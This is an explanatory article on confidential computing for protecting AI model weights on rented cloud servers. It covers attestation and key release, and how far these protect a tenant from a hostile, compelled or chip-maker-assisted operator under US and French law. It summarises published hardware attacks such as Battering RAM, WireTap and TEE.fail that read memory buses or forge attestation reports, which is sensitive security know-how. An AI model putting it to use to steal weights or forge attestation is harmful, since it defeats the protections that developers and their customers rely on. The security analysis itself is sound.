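# Why confidential computing protects tenants from cloud operators but not data owners from compulsion

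## What confidential computing is and whom it was built to keep out

Confidential computing is a way of running programs so that whoever operates the computer cannot read the data. It depends on a feature of certain processors called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a hardware-isolated area for code and data. The rest of the machine, including the operating system, should be unable to read or change what is inside. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sell chips with this feature, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out machines that use it or something similar.

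Confidential computing matters most in the cloud, where a customer (the tenant) rents computing capacity from a cloud operator, the company that owns or runs the machines. A hospital might use a TEE to analyse patient records on rented hardware. An AI developer might use one to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, because anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the AI security field, recommends confidential computing to companies and governments to guard against theft of weights and training code.

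### Why a running program exposes its data

Data is at rest when it is stored on a disk, in transit when it is crossing a network, and in use when a program is working on it in memory. In *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing*, a paper from Microsoft, Russinovich, Costa and colleagues (2021) note that cloud operators already systematically encrypt data at rest and in transit, with keys that belong to particular tenants. An intruder who gets into the data centre without the keys finds only ciphertext.

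Data in use is harder to protect, because a processor has to read numbers in order to multiply them. Inference, or getting an answer from an AI model, consists largely of multiplying matrices of weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, starts from the fact that this computation needs full access to the inputs, outputs and weights. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

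The program decrypts its data, and the unencrypted weights stay in memory for as long as it runs. On an ordinary cloud server, the program runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares one physical machine with others. The operator's hypervisor, the software that divides up the physical machine, runs underneath. In mainstream designs, as Russinovich and colleagues describe them, the hypervisor stores the virtual machine's state between turns on the processor and has full access to its memory. The operator can therefore read a tenant's memory with software it already runs, without breaking in. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who or what could read weights and prompts from such a server: the hypervisor, the host operating system, another tenant with enough privilege, or a person with physical access.

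### What the hardware changes

A TEE is supposed to prevent everyone on that list from reading the data inside it. Processors do this with access checks and encryption. Intel's SGX, for example, protects regions of memory inside a single program. The processor blocks reads from outside a region and encrypts the region's data whenever it leaves the chip's caches for main memory.

Later designs protect a whole virtual machine. AMD developed this protection in stages, each closing another route of attack. The original version, SEV, encrypted the virtual machine's memory. AMD then added encryption for the processor's registers, which hold the values in use, each time control passed to the hypervisor. The hypervisor could still tamper with the tables that map memory addresses and so feed the virtual machine stale or misplaced data. SEV-SNP, the current version, prevents this, and Intel's TDX gives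 similar guarantees.

These protections have to start in hardware because each layer of software is controlled by the layer below it. Otherwise, an operator could imitate a trusted execution environment (TEE) in software and read everything inside it. Chip makers therefore give each device its own secret, for instance by recording it in tiny fuses at the end of manufacture, and issue a certificate for the matching public key. A remote party can use that certificate to tell a real chip from a fake.

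AI models run mostly on GPUs, so the protection has to reach those too. NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts the link between the main processor and the GPU, and the links between one GPU and another. Accounts of the GPU's own memory conflict. Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted there as well. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing the theft of weights from GPU memory, describes the weights as sitting there in plain form behind access controls, because decrypting them on every pass through the model would cost too much. The second account is probably right: the encrypted paths that Asad and Grunseid themselves list and measure are the copies between processor and GPU, the command channel, and the GPU-to-GPU links. (Russinovich and colleagues had foreseen this in 2021, when they wrote that physical packaging could protect the memory of some accelerators and make encryption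 there less relevant.)

Confidential computing slows work little enough to be practical. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same eight-GPU server with confidential mode on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3 percent of throughput. Training across all eight GPUs lost 10 to 13 percent, and inference software as shipped lost 30 to 40 percent, mostly because of avoidable settings. They measured only speed and assumed the security guarantee holds.

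The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. For a TEE, that means the chip, its firmware and the code that the tenant puts inside. That code can be a single function in an enclave, the smallest format that Russinovich and colleagues describe, but a confidential virtual machine contains an entire operating system with its many background services. The administrator of a confidential virtual machine ordinarily works for the tenant and, as Russinovich and colleagues note, can read and write everything in it.

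### A weights file on a rented machine

Suppose a developer has trained a model and rents machines from a cloud operator to serve it to customers. The operator stores the encrypted weights file, while the developer keeps the decryption key in a key service, a system that stores keys and uses them only under set rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design for this situation, and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out nearly the same sequence of steps as a reference for companies that want to build it.

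The developer does some work in advance. It builds an image, the complete package of software that will run inside the TEE, whose job is to load a model and answer requests. The image itself holds no secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against putting any there, since anyone who reverse-engineers the image could find them. The developer then encrypts the weights and writes a release policy, the rule that states which code may receive the key. After that:

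1. **Loading.** The operator prepares the firmware, assigns the GPUs and launches the developer's image in a TEE. A helper program outside the TEE, also under the operator's control, carries messages and the encrypted weights in and out.
2. **Measurement.** As the image loads, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that comes out different if anyone has changed the code.
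3. **Attestation report.** A verifier working for the key service sends a fresh random number. The hardware assembles a report that contains the measurement, the type and state of the chip, the random number, and a public key that the code in the TEE has just generated. It signs the report with a key whose certificate leads back to the chip maker. The GPU supplies evidence of its own.
4. **Check.** The verifier tests the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent (otherwise somebody could replay last month's report), and compares the measurement with the values in the policy.
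5. **Key release.** If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights key with the public key from the report and sends it back. The operator's helper program carries this message too, but cannot open it, because the matching private key exists only inside the TEE.
6. **Decryption.** The code in the TEE decrypts the weights, loads them onto the GPU and starts answering requests.

Steps 3 and 4 are remote attestation, and most of the protection depends on them. In a version of *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for container clusters, NVIDIA explains that a workload must prove that it is the approved image on approved hardware before it can get the key. Without attestation, Russinovich and colleagues write, encrypting a virtual machine that the operator supplies and the tenant cannot check is "largely security theater", since the tenant is still trusting the operator completely.

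A measurement is a hash that lets a remote party tell one program from another and detect changes, but it does not show whether the program is good or bad, as Schoen (2003) explained in *Trusted Computing*, an early critique from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Suppose the developer approves an image that decrypts the weights and then sends an unencrypted copy to an outside address. The report on that image would be genuine, so the check would succeed, the key service would release the key, and the copy would go out. Isolating the program from the host would not prevent this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore insist that the program in the TEE do nothing with the weights beyond what inference requires, and they want every party to be able to audit its source code.

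### What each party can do

Of the four parties in this example, the developer is both the tenant and the data owner, the party that decides which code may process the data and who may receive the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use "data owner" for the person who types in the prompts, but prompts are a separate secret, and when the weights need protecting, the data owner is the developer. A government authority has no role in the attestation sequence and acts through compulsion, a legally enforceable demand that a person or company hand over data or help someone else obtain it.

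| Party | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (tenant and data owner) | Build and approve the image, write the release policy, hold the weights key | Physical control of the machines; any way to keep them running if the operator stops them |
| Cloud operator | Launch, stop or delete the workload; copy the encrypted file; watch and block traffic | The weights key and the plain weights, as long as the TEE holds |
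| Chip maker | Put the secret into each chip, certify it, supply firmware | Any ordinary role in handling the weights or their key |
| Government authority | Order any of the others to act, where it has jurisdiction | Any power over the keys except through the party it orders |

The operator's row follows NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, in which the operator controls launch and availability but is not trusted with unencrypted weights, model keys or the content of requests. The row also depends on the operator having no access to the key service. Cloud operators sell their own key services, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that a developer who uses one gives the operator a technical means of obtaining the key.

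The whole arrangement depends on the chip maker, because every check in step 4 ends at a certificate that the chip maker issued. If its signing keys leaked, a thief could forge reports for a TEE that did not exist, and the developer's key service would send the weights key to an impostor.

An authority can obtain only what the recipient of its order is able to provide. An operator ordered to hand over the weights can produce the encrypted file and perhaps records of who used the machine and when. A developer given the same order can produce the decrypted weights, because it has the key.

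### The industry's definition and threat model

The standard definition of confidential computing comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body formed in 2019 whose members include Microsoft, Google, Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA. Its paper *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2020, last revised in November 2022) defines the field as protecting data in use by "performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". This definition doesn't require a cloud, and the Consortium means it to also cover a company's own servers, phones and other devices, GPUs and network cards.

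A TEE, on the Consortium's account, must give some level of assurance of three properties:

- **Data confidentiality:** unauthorized entities cannot view data in use within the TEE.
- **Data integrity:** unauthorized entities cannot add, remove or alter that data.
- **Code integrity:** unauthorized entities cannot add, remove or alter the code that runs there.

Attestation is part of the definition but is not one of these properties. The Consortium lists it separately as a feature that a particular TEE may or may not offer. The developer in the example needs it, because without an attestation report the key service would have no grounds for releasing a key.

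The Consortium's examples of unauthorized parties include software on the host machine (the hypervisor, the host's operating system, and any other program running there) and the people and companies who run the machine or can reach it (administrators, service providers, the infrastructure's owner, and anyone else with physical access to the equipment). The party that supplied the data and approved the code is not on the list, as one would expect, since that party does the authorizing. When the Consortium concludes that confidential computing can protect data against "adversarial owners", it means the owner of the computer, not the owner of the data.

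The Consortium's stated goal is to reduce the access that a platform's "owner/operator/pwner" has to data and code inside the TEE ("pwner" is hacker slang for someone who has taken over a machine), enough that attacking during execution is no longer economically or logically viable. It acknowledges that there is no absolute security and that some attackers, including nation states and some academic institutions, weigh the economics differently. It then sorts attacks by whether the technology tries to stop them.

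| Kind of attack | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A hostile hypervisor, operating system or firmware | In scope |
| Protocol | Subverting attestation, or the delivery of code and data | In scope |
| Cryptographic | A cipher that new mathematics or faster computers have weakened | In scope |
| Basic physical | Reading chilled memory chips, tapping a bus, plugging a device into a port | In scope |
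| Basic supply-chain | Adding a debugging port to the machine | In scope |
| Sophisticated physical | Scraping a chip open, probing it with an electron microscope | Out of scope |
| Hardware supply-chain | Tampering with a processor, or with its keys, during manufacture | Out of scope |
| Availability | Flooding the service or otherwise making it unusable | Out of scope |

The Consortium acknowledges that vendors draw these boundaries differently, especially for attacks that roll memory back to an earlier state or replay old data.

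Side channels are leaks through physical effects such as timing or power use. The Consortium gives the example of a TEE that processes a secret number bit by bit, doing a doubling for every bit and an extra addition whenever the bit is 1. If an addition draws a different amount of power from a doubling, someone measuring the processor's power use can work out the whole number. The programmer can close this leak by inserting a dummy addition for each 0. The Consortium therefore treats side channels as a responsibility shared by chip vendors, other suppliers and application developers, and it acknowledges that researchers have demonstrated such attacks on certain TEEs.

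Legal demands appear in neither half of the table. The omission matters little for a demand to the operator, who would still have to use one of the listed attacks to get the unencrypted data. The TEE resists those attacks to the same degree whether the operator is acting under orders or out of curiosity. A demand to the data owner doesn't correspond to any row, because the owner would not need to attack anything to get the data.

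### The promise to tenants

Russinovich and colleagues wrote the fullest early statement of what confidential computing was meant to give cloud customers. Russinovich was chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, so this is a seller's account, though a technically candid one. They observe that tenants trust their operators to different degrees. Some trust them fully. Others worry about fellow tenants, software bugs or a dishonest technician in the data centre, and others must comply with strict privacy rules. Some doubt that the operator is willing or able to follow its own stated policies. A few may also worry that a subpoena or some other legal action will reach their data in a country where the operator does business.

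To address these worries, the paper proposes giving tenants a small trusted computing base (TCB) for their sensitive work, technical enforcement where there had been only business policy, and openness about the remaining risks. A tenant can specify exactly which hardware and software can access its code and data, and verify that the specification holds. The workload can then be hidden from the operator, and tenants, in the paper's words, "retain full control over their secrets".

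The remark about subpoenas shows that legal demands on the cloud operator were part of the case for the technology from early on. A tenant in one country may use a cloud whose operator answers to courts in another, and the tenant would rather those courts could not get its data from the operator without its knowledge. Confidential computing addresses this concern by leaving the operator with nothing readable to hand over, to the extent that the TEE withstands an operator trying to break it. The paper makes no comparable promise about a subpoena served on the tenant, which has full control over its secrets and can therefore disclose them.

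### Earlier trusted hardware and the owner of the device

Cloud tenants were late to benefit from this kind of hardware. Around 2003, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD were promoting "trusted computing" for personal computers, with isolated memory, keys tied to particular software on a particular machine, and remote attestation. Anderson (2003), a Cambridge security researcher, wrote in a hostile guide, *\`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, that the original motive was digital rights management, which would let customers play films and music on their computers but not copy them.

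In Anderson's example, a chip in the PC records a hash of the machine's hardware and software at start-up. When the customer wants to watch *Snow White*, the chip certifies to Disney's server that the PC is running an authorized player, properly shielded from other programs. The server sends the encrypted film, and the chip makes the key available only to that player, under a policy from a server that the application's owner controls. The developer's sequence of 2025 is roughly the same, with the weights file in place of the film and the approved image in place of the player. Disney corresponds to the developer, and the person who bought the PC corresponds to the cloud operator.

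Schoen objected to designs that treated a computer's owner as one more attacker. He welcomed attestation's ability to stop a virus from secretly changing a computer's software, but it could equally stop the owner from changing it on purpose. He wanted a modification that would let a PC owner's wishes always prevail over those of whoever had loaded software or data onto the machine. That is an attractive idea for home computers. In a data centre, however, the cloud operator owns the machine, and the same modification would give the operator back the access that tenants are paying to block.

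Microsoft first built its Pluton security subsystem for the Xbox One game console. Russinovich and colleagues propose Pluton, among other subsystems, as a foundation for confidential computing. They say such hardware traditionally protected someone who offers a service on a device, such as a game publisher, from misuse, while confidential computing must also protect third parties from people who hold the device. They say this protection fails if firmware signed by the cloud operator can directly access the chip's secret.

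The roles shift again in a newer arrangement, in which an AI company ships its encrypted model to a business customer that runs it on its own machines. In NVIDIA's published design for this, the AI company retains "exclusive control" of the weights, while the customer decides which inputs go in and where the outputs go. The hardware then guards the weights against the customer as well as whoever operates the platform. A claim that data in a TEE is "protected" can therefore be tested only if it names both the party whose secret it is and the party holding the machine that must be kept from reading it, as in "the developer's weights are safe from the cloud operator."

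Anderson had already described how courts could use this shift of control. Objects made on trusted-computing systems, he wrote, would remain under the control of their creators, not of the person whose machine stored them. So if a court found a paper defamatory, it could compel the author to censor it, and if she refused, it could order the company that wrote her word processor to delete it. Either could do so without physical access to the reader's computer.

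## How far a tenant is protected from a hostile or compelled cloud operator

A cloud operator is better placed to attack a TEE than almost anyone else. It owns the machines, employs the technicians who open them, runs the hypervisor, and chooses which processor each workload runs on. A developer who keeps encrypted model weights on a rented server needs to know whether the operator could read them, and whether a government could compel it to try.

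### The French cybersecurity agency's verdict

ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, advises customers who consider their cloud provider untrusted or potentially hostile not to rely on confidential computing, because an active attacker in the provider's position could exploit too many known vulnerabilities (*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing*, 2025). It recommends that these customers move to a provider they trust, or run their own hardware in a building they control and add confidential computing as an extra layer of protection.

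The agency distinguishes four types of attacker:

| Attacker | Example | The agency's view |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | A program in a neighbouring virtual machine | Ordinary isolation should suffice; a confidential virtual machine adds a useful layer |
| Malicious administrator | A rogue employee or partner | Confidential computing is the only hardware-based protection on the market, and it has serious gaps |
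| Physical attacker | A malicious cloud provider | Vendors do not promise to resist this |
| Manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain | A chip foundry, or someone with great power to coerce suppliers | Vendors do not promise to resist this either |

The operator appears in two of these rows. Vendors built TEEs to stop a rogue employee who attacks through software. But the company can also send someone to the rack, which makes it a physical attacker, and ANSSI notes that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what their products resist. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts basic physical attacks as in scope, so a customer who reads only its paper will expect a protection that Intel and AMD, both members, decline to offer.

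Even an administrator who never touches the hardware can attack a confidential virtual machine. An ordinary operating system is designed to assume that the machine beneath it is trustworthy, but in a confidential virtual machine the hypervisor controls much of what the operating system sees as hardware. Researchers have changed the behaviour of protected virtual machines by injecting unexpected interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and handle something else. Others have stepped through a protected program one instruction at a time and inferred secrets from the pattern of its activity. Tenants can harden their software against some of these attacks, but this slows the software and requires expertise. ANSSI observes that the vendors themselves do not consider several kinds of side-channel attack mitigated.

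The agency still recommends that cloud customers turn on confidential virtual machines where they can, because these machines block the direct memory reads that any administrator could otherwise perform. But researchers have regularly bypassed these protections in the ten years they have existed, and when the agency wrote, there was no Common Criteria profile (the standard basis for an independent security evaluation) for this kind of remote execution.

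### The operator's firmware and key service

The trusted computing base of a confidential virtual machine should contain nothing from the operator, but in practice the operator often supplies some of the software in it and sometimes manages the keys.

A virtual machine starts by running its firmware, which finds and starts the operating system. Cloud providers typically supply both the firmware and a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that records measurements while a computer starts up. Some providers run the virtual TPM beside the hypervisor, outside the TEE, where the tenant cannot verify it.

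Firmware that the tenant can't inspect undermines attestation. The hardware measures only what the host loads at the start, so each stage has to check the next before handing over if the first measurement is to cover the whole chain. But a hash of unknown firmware shows only that the firmware hasn't changed. ANSSI found that providers often do not offer the firmware for review, or do not let customers add their own certificate for checking the next stage. The checks also usually stop once the core of the operating system has started, before the tenant's program runs. ANSSI judged it impossible to attest every step on the confidential virtual machines that clouds were selling in October 2025, and warned that a rogue administrator could use any of these gaps to insert code.

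The developer in the weights example can avoid much of this. Some cloud products let the customer control all the code in a single-program enclave, although moving an existing application into one is hard. The other option is to rent a bare-metal server, a whole physical machine without the operator's hypervisor. Tenants can install firmware there that they have read and measured, but they need expert engineers to do it securely.

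The key service is a simpler but worse problem. Many tenants use the operator's own service because it is integrated with everything else they rent, and so they give the weights key to the company that the TEE should exclude. Importing their own key into that service doesn't help, since they must still trust the operator to use it only as instructed. ANSSI recommends a separate key provider or a key service that the tenant runs. This makes the system somewhat less reliable, because an outage at either company, or on the link between them, stops it.

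A similar problem arises whenever the protected program sends readable data to the operator's databases, identity systems or monitoring tools. The tenant then has to trust the operator's entire environment and loses most of the benefit of the TEE.

### Reading secrets off the memory bus

Three projects published in the autumn of 2025 monitored a server's memory bus, the wiring between the processor and its memory, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier researchers had put the cost at around $170,000, so for years it was easy to think of physical attacks as practical only in a laboratory.

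The cheapest was Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham. Their device is a small circuit board that sits between processor and memory and costs under 50 euros. With it they extracted sensitive data from servers protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV. Intel and AMD had countered BadRAM, an earlier attack from the same team, with software fixes, but Battering RAM exploits a weakness in the way the chips encrypt memory. The researchers say an attacker might get to the motherboard through maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance, and that the attack leaves no trace.

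WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used a passive listening device to recover a key that an SGX machine uses to sign attestation reports. Like Battering RAM, it worked on servers with DDR4 memory, an older standard, so a customer could still hope that newer machines were safe.

The same group then attacked newer servers that use DDR5 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe equipment that a hobbyist could assemble from second-hand parts for under $1,000. On a fifth-generation Intel Xeon server whose attestation status was fully up to date, they extracted the key that Intel certifies for that machine, which let them sign reports for software running outside any TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation check while running the work unprotected, by presenting evidence from a different computer as their own. On AMD's Zen 5 servers, they extracted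 signing keys from a program in a confidential virtual machine, despite a feature that AMD had added to hide the encrypted memory from hypervisors.

These results are worse for the weights file than eavesdropping would be, because a forged report can get the developer's key service to send the weights key to a machine whose administrator can read everything. The attacker doesn't need to touch the server in the data centre, since a key extracted from one accepted Intel machine can sign reports for software running on any other machine.

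All three attacks rely on the same property of server chips, which is that they encrypt memory deterministically. Identical data at the same address always produces identical ciphertext, so a watcher who cannot read a value can still see it recur, and can sometimes work back to what it was. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up the stronger encryption on servers in order to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. (Most current language models would not fit in 512 megabytes, so a return to the old design would be no help to an AI developer.)

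Neither Intel nor AMD accepted that its product had failed. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected, but repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason. SecurityWeek reported that both companies had responded similarly to Battering RAM, though Intel also said that an encryption feature on some Xeon processors can provide additional protection, and urged customers to guard their machines.

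Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) argues that the exclusion defeats the purpose of the product, because physical access is "exactly the threat model" that secure enclaves should address. The makers can reply that big clouds use guards, cameras and controlled procurement to keep strangers away from the machines. Those measures do little to protect tenants from the operator, which employs the guards. TEE.fail also requires the attacker to control the operating system's kernel, which is a second serious hurdle for an outsider but not for the operator, which installed the operating system.

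### Repairs and new attacks in 2026

A full repair needs new chips. Intel indicated to the TEE.fail researchers that no microcode update could change the memory encryption on existing processors. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) judged it unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for a robust hardware fix, and instead proposed a way to establish who looks after a machine.

Every processor with a TEE has a unique identifier that appears in its attestation report or in the maker's certificate. Under Sakurai's scheme, an organisation that runs servers signs a certificate for each of its processors. The developer's key service performs ordinary attestation, then checks that the identifier in the evidence matches one the organisation has certified. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests. Intel has a comparable mechanism called Platform Ownership Endorsements. AMD can give a registered cloud provider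 a signing key that ties each report to that provider.

These schemes improve protection against thieves. Somebody who extracts a key from a server at home can no longer pass that server off as part of a well-guarded data centre, and a dishonest technician would have to tamper with a registered machine where colleagues might notice. The schemes don't protect against a dishonest operator, because the operator signs the certificates. Sakurai explicitly excludes anyone with physical access to the organisation's own machines from the threat model. The best available defence against physical attacks is therefore to make sure that a reputable cloud company has the machine, which means tenants still have to trust the company they had hoped to trust less by using confidential computing.

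An operator may not need to open the machine. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the secret at the root of attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They assumed an attacker who fully controls the host and can replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which fairly describes a cloud operator.

AMD had designed Milan to contain the damage from firmware flaws. The chip derives a different signing key for each firmware version by hashing the root secret repeatedly, with fewer rounds for newer versions. Hashing is one-way, so an attacker who breaks old firmware and steals its key cannot compute the key for the patched version. Shen and Qin had the root secret itself, so they could compute every key and forge valid reports for any firmware version, including one with every known flaw fixed.

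The attack was demonstrated on AMD's Milan processors, not on later ones. A developer can use a release policy that refuses Milan chips, but will then have fewer machines to rent. Tenants who only require the latest firmware version are relying on a version number that a Milan chip's operator could falsify.

### What a chip maker could add

A government might go to the chip maker instead of the operator, since the maker's certificate is what every attestation check depends on. The maker knows either the key that signs a machine's reports or the secret from which that key is derived, Sakurai writes, and where a cloud provider uses AMD's provider-specific keys, AMD manages the seeds. A chip maker acting under an order could therefore forge reports without needing a circuit board or a firmware flaw. It could also certify a new key under any processor identifier, which would get past a list of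 approved machines.

Chip makers also sign firmware, including some that enforces the isolation. A version that leaked the contents of tenants' memory would look to them like a routine security update if it had a genuine signature and a plausible version number. Refusing updates is not a sensible defense, because old firmware has published vulnerabilities.

This help would not be enough on its own, because the chip maker does not have the weights file, and a forged report is useful only to someone who can submit it to the developer's key service and use the key it returns. In most cases the authority would also need either the operator's cooperation or a stolen copy of the encrypted file and a way to impersonate the developer's server.

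The nearest well-known public case to a chip maker receiving such an order is from 2016, when a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign software that would remove the limits on guessing an iPhone's passcode. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a broad statute from 1789. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the demand once it had found another way into the phone, so no appeal court decided whether a manufacturer must sign software that defeats its own product's security. An intelligence agency's order to a chip maker could well carry a duty of secrecy, in which case a lack of published examples would prove little.

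### What US law asks of an operator that holds only ciphertext

Most legal orders require operators to hand over data, not to attack a processor. In US criminal investigations, the main statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress amended in 2018 through the CLOUD Act. The 1986 act covers communication services and companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public, including operators that rent servers to AI developers. Investigators generally need a warrant for content, including documents that customers keep in the cloud, but they can obtain some account and transaction records without one.

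The CLOUD Act requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever in the world the data is. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's challenge to a warrant for e-mails on servers in Ireland, and the new law made the case moot. A US parent company must produce data it can get from a foreign subsidiary. Under the Act, a provider can object that an order conflicts with foreign law only if the foreign country has a suitable agreement with the United States, and by early 2025 only Britain and Australia had signed one.

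A tenant's TEE also raises the question of whether an operator "controls" a file it holds but cannot read. Legal scholars at the University of Cologne addressed a version of this question in a March 2025 opinion for the German interior ministry, which had asked whether a US cloud operator could escape its duties by locking itself out of its own cloud.

Some scholars think a cloud operator could probably avoid a duty to disclose the contents of its cloud if it stores only ciphertext and others alone can decrypt it. The Stored Communications Act neither requires nor forbids any form of encryption. A disclosure order requires the operator to have possession, custody or control of the contents, which such an operator likely lacks. It also could not check whether its cloud contained the material that the order described.

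The scholars then qualify much of this. US procedure expects parties to keep evidence that they know, or ought to know, will matter in a lawsuit, and courts impose fines when evidence is lost, sometimes even by accident. Investigators can separately order a provider to preserve data. The statute's words "preserve, backup, or disclose" might also imply a general duty to store data, but the scholars reach no conclusion on this. They say an operator that regularly receives government demands, and has made itself unable to meet them, could face heavy fines, criminal penalties or both. They doubt that an operator can escape its obligations by making itself technically unable to access the data.

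This warning dominated the press coverage after a freedom-of-information request made the opinion public. The heise online article *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* reports that encryption does not necessarily remove the duty to disclose and may expose the provider to penalties. It omits the opinion's finding that the duty probably would not apply in the first place.

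That omitted finding looks like the stronger part of the opinion when applied to a tenant's TEE. An operator can preserve the encrypted weights file and its logs and hand both over, which gives investigators everything the operator ever had. The unencrypted contents of the tenant's memory were never among the operator's records, so it is hard to see how the operator could have destroyed them. The Cologne scholars cite a 2007 New York ruling that the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party has notice that the evidence is relevant to litigation. Under that reasoning, an operator that held the keys and deleted them after the first warrant arrived would be at risk. The reasoning applies much less well to an operator that sold machines under the same design to every customer from the start, though a court might not accept this argument.

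The scholars also mention, as a theoretical possibility, that the government could seize the servers and try to decrypt the data, but they do not say how realistic this is. Battering RAM came out six months later. Even so, a server loses the contents of its memory when unplugged, so agents who carried one away would have only an encrypted disk. They would do better to leave it running and work on it in place, with the operator's help.

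### Orders that demand assistance

The law is least settled on whether a government can require that help. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica article, notes that big clouds make a TEE.fail-style attack harder for outsiders, but that it is unclear whether governments with valid subpoenas could compel those clouds to attack their own TEEs.

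Intelligence law comes closer to such a power than the Stored Communications Act does. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through service providers. A special court approves the general rules once a year, but no judge issues warrants for individual targets. In 2022 an unnamed company, reportedly a data centre for cloud computing, persuaded the court that the law did not cover it. Congress responded in 2024 by extending the law to cover any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

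A TEE removes the operator's access to data but not to equipment, so the operator still appears to fit the wider definition. Section 702 relies on compelled assistance from providers, and the University of Cologne opinion does not settle whether that assistance could include fitting a device to a motherboard. At the time of the opinion, the section was due to lapse on 20 April 2026 unless Congress extended it. The agencies can also collect data without a provider's cooperation. Executive Order 12333 authorises collection outside the United States, and the National Security Agency has confirmed that this includes exploiting weaknesses in telecommunications infrastructure.

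France's certification scheme for cloud providers, SecNumCloud, has a section on protecting data from the laws of countries outside Europe. ANSSI, which runs the scheme, states that confidential computing alone is not enough to meet that section's requirements, mostly for technical reasons. If a provider has the physical means to read the data, the customer's safety from a foreign order depends on how much help the provider can be required to give under the foreign law, and customers in Europe have little influence over that.

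### What Microsoft and Amazon have promised

Microsoft says publicly that it gives no government its encryption keys or the ability to break its encryption. On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's agreement. He said under oath that he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened.

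This was an honest answer to a broad question, though people have quoted it as proof that no American cloud is safe. Microsoft can read a lot of what it hosts because many of its services have to process readable data. If its objections to a valid US order for that data fail, it has little choice but to hand the data over. The senators did not ask about attested workloads whose keys the customer holds. For those, Microsoft could have made a narrower but better-supported promise that it would have only ciphertext to hand over.

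Amazon Web Services stated in 2025 that, since it began reporting the figure in 2020, it had not disclosed to the US government any enterprise or government customer's content stored outside the United States. That record doesn't protect customers against future orders. Amazon also states that its staff have no way to log in to its Nitro servers or read a customer's memory on them. This would matter a great deal under an ordinary disclosure order, but Amazon designs and controls Nitro, so customers still have to take its word for it.

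### Four cases, graded

The grades below apply if the developer runs its key service outside the operator's control, attests as much of the software as the cloud allows, and refuses chips whose attestation is known to be broken.

| Who wants the weights | Protection | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A curious employee with administrator rights | Good | The ordinary ways of reading a tenant's memory no longer work, and the remaining ones take skill and preparation |
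| A determined operator | Weak | It has the machines, the host software, often the firmware, and unlimited time |
| An operator under order | Good if the order is for data, weak if it is for help in breaking in | It has only ciphertext to disclose, but it has a determined operator's means of attack |
| A state that can also reach the chip maker | None worth relying on | The evidence that the developer checks comes from the party under pressure |

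Confidential computing protects a tenant less well against a cloud employee whose job includes opening servers. A maintenance technician with a 50-euro device and a colleague who administers the host can do most of what a determined operator can, so the cloud company's security matters more than the processor's.

Although this protection is weak, even a determined operator would find an attack difficult. It would have to target a particular customer, involve several skilled people and keep them quiet, and risk its whole business if one of them talked. Many tenants will reasonably decide that no large cloud company would do this of its own accord. They can rely less on that reasoning under a government order, because the operator would be obeying the law and might be legally required to keep the matter secret.

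## Who decides which code runs and which keys are released

Even if the hardware works as intended, so that no cloud operator can read a tenant's memory or forge an attestation report, whoever writes the release policy must still decide which programs may receive the weights key. In the weights example, that is the developer. The chip can't make this decision, because an attestation report only identifies the program that a machine has loaded.

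### The release rule

A basic release policy fits on one line:

> Release key *k* only if the chip maker's signature is valid, *m* ∈ *M*, and *f* ≥ *v*.

The measurement *m* and the firmware version *f* come from the attestation report. *M* is the set of approved measurements (∈ means "is in"), and *v* is the oldest firmware version that the policy accepts. The rule leaves out the freshness check and the encryption of *k* for the attested program.

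The chip supplies *m*, *f* and the signature. Whoever writes the policy chooses *M*, *v* and whose signatures the key service accepts, since the service trusts a chip maker only after someone has configured it to do so.

The rule does not depend on what a program does, so a program that leaks the weights can satisfy it. Adding a hash to *M* leaves existing entries valid, so a developer can approve an extra program without interrupting the one customers are using.

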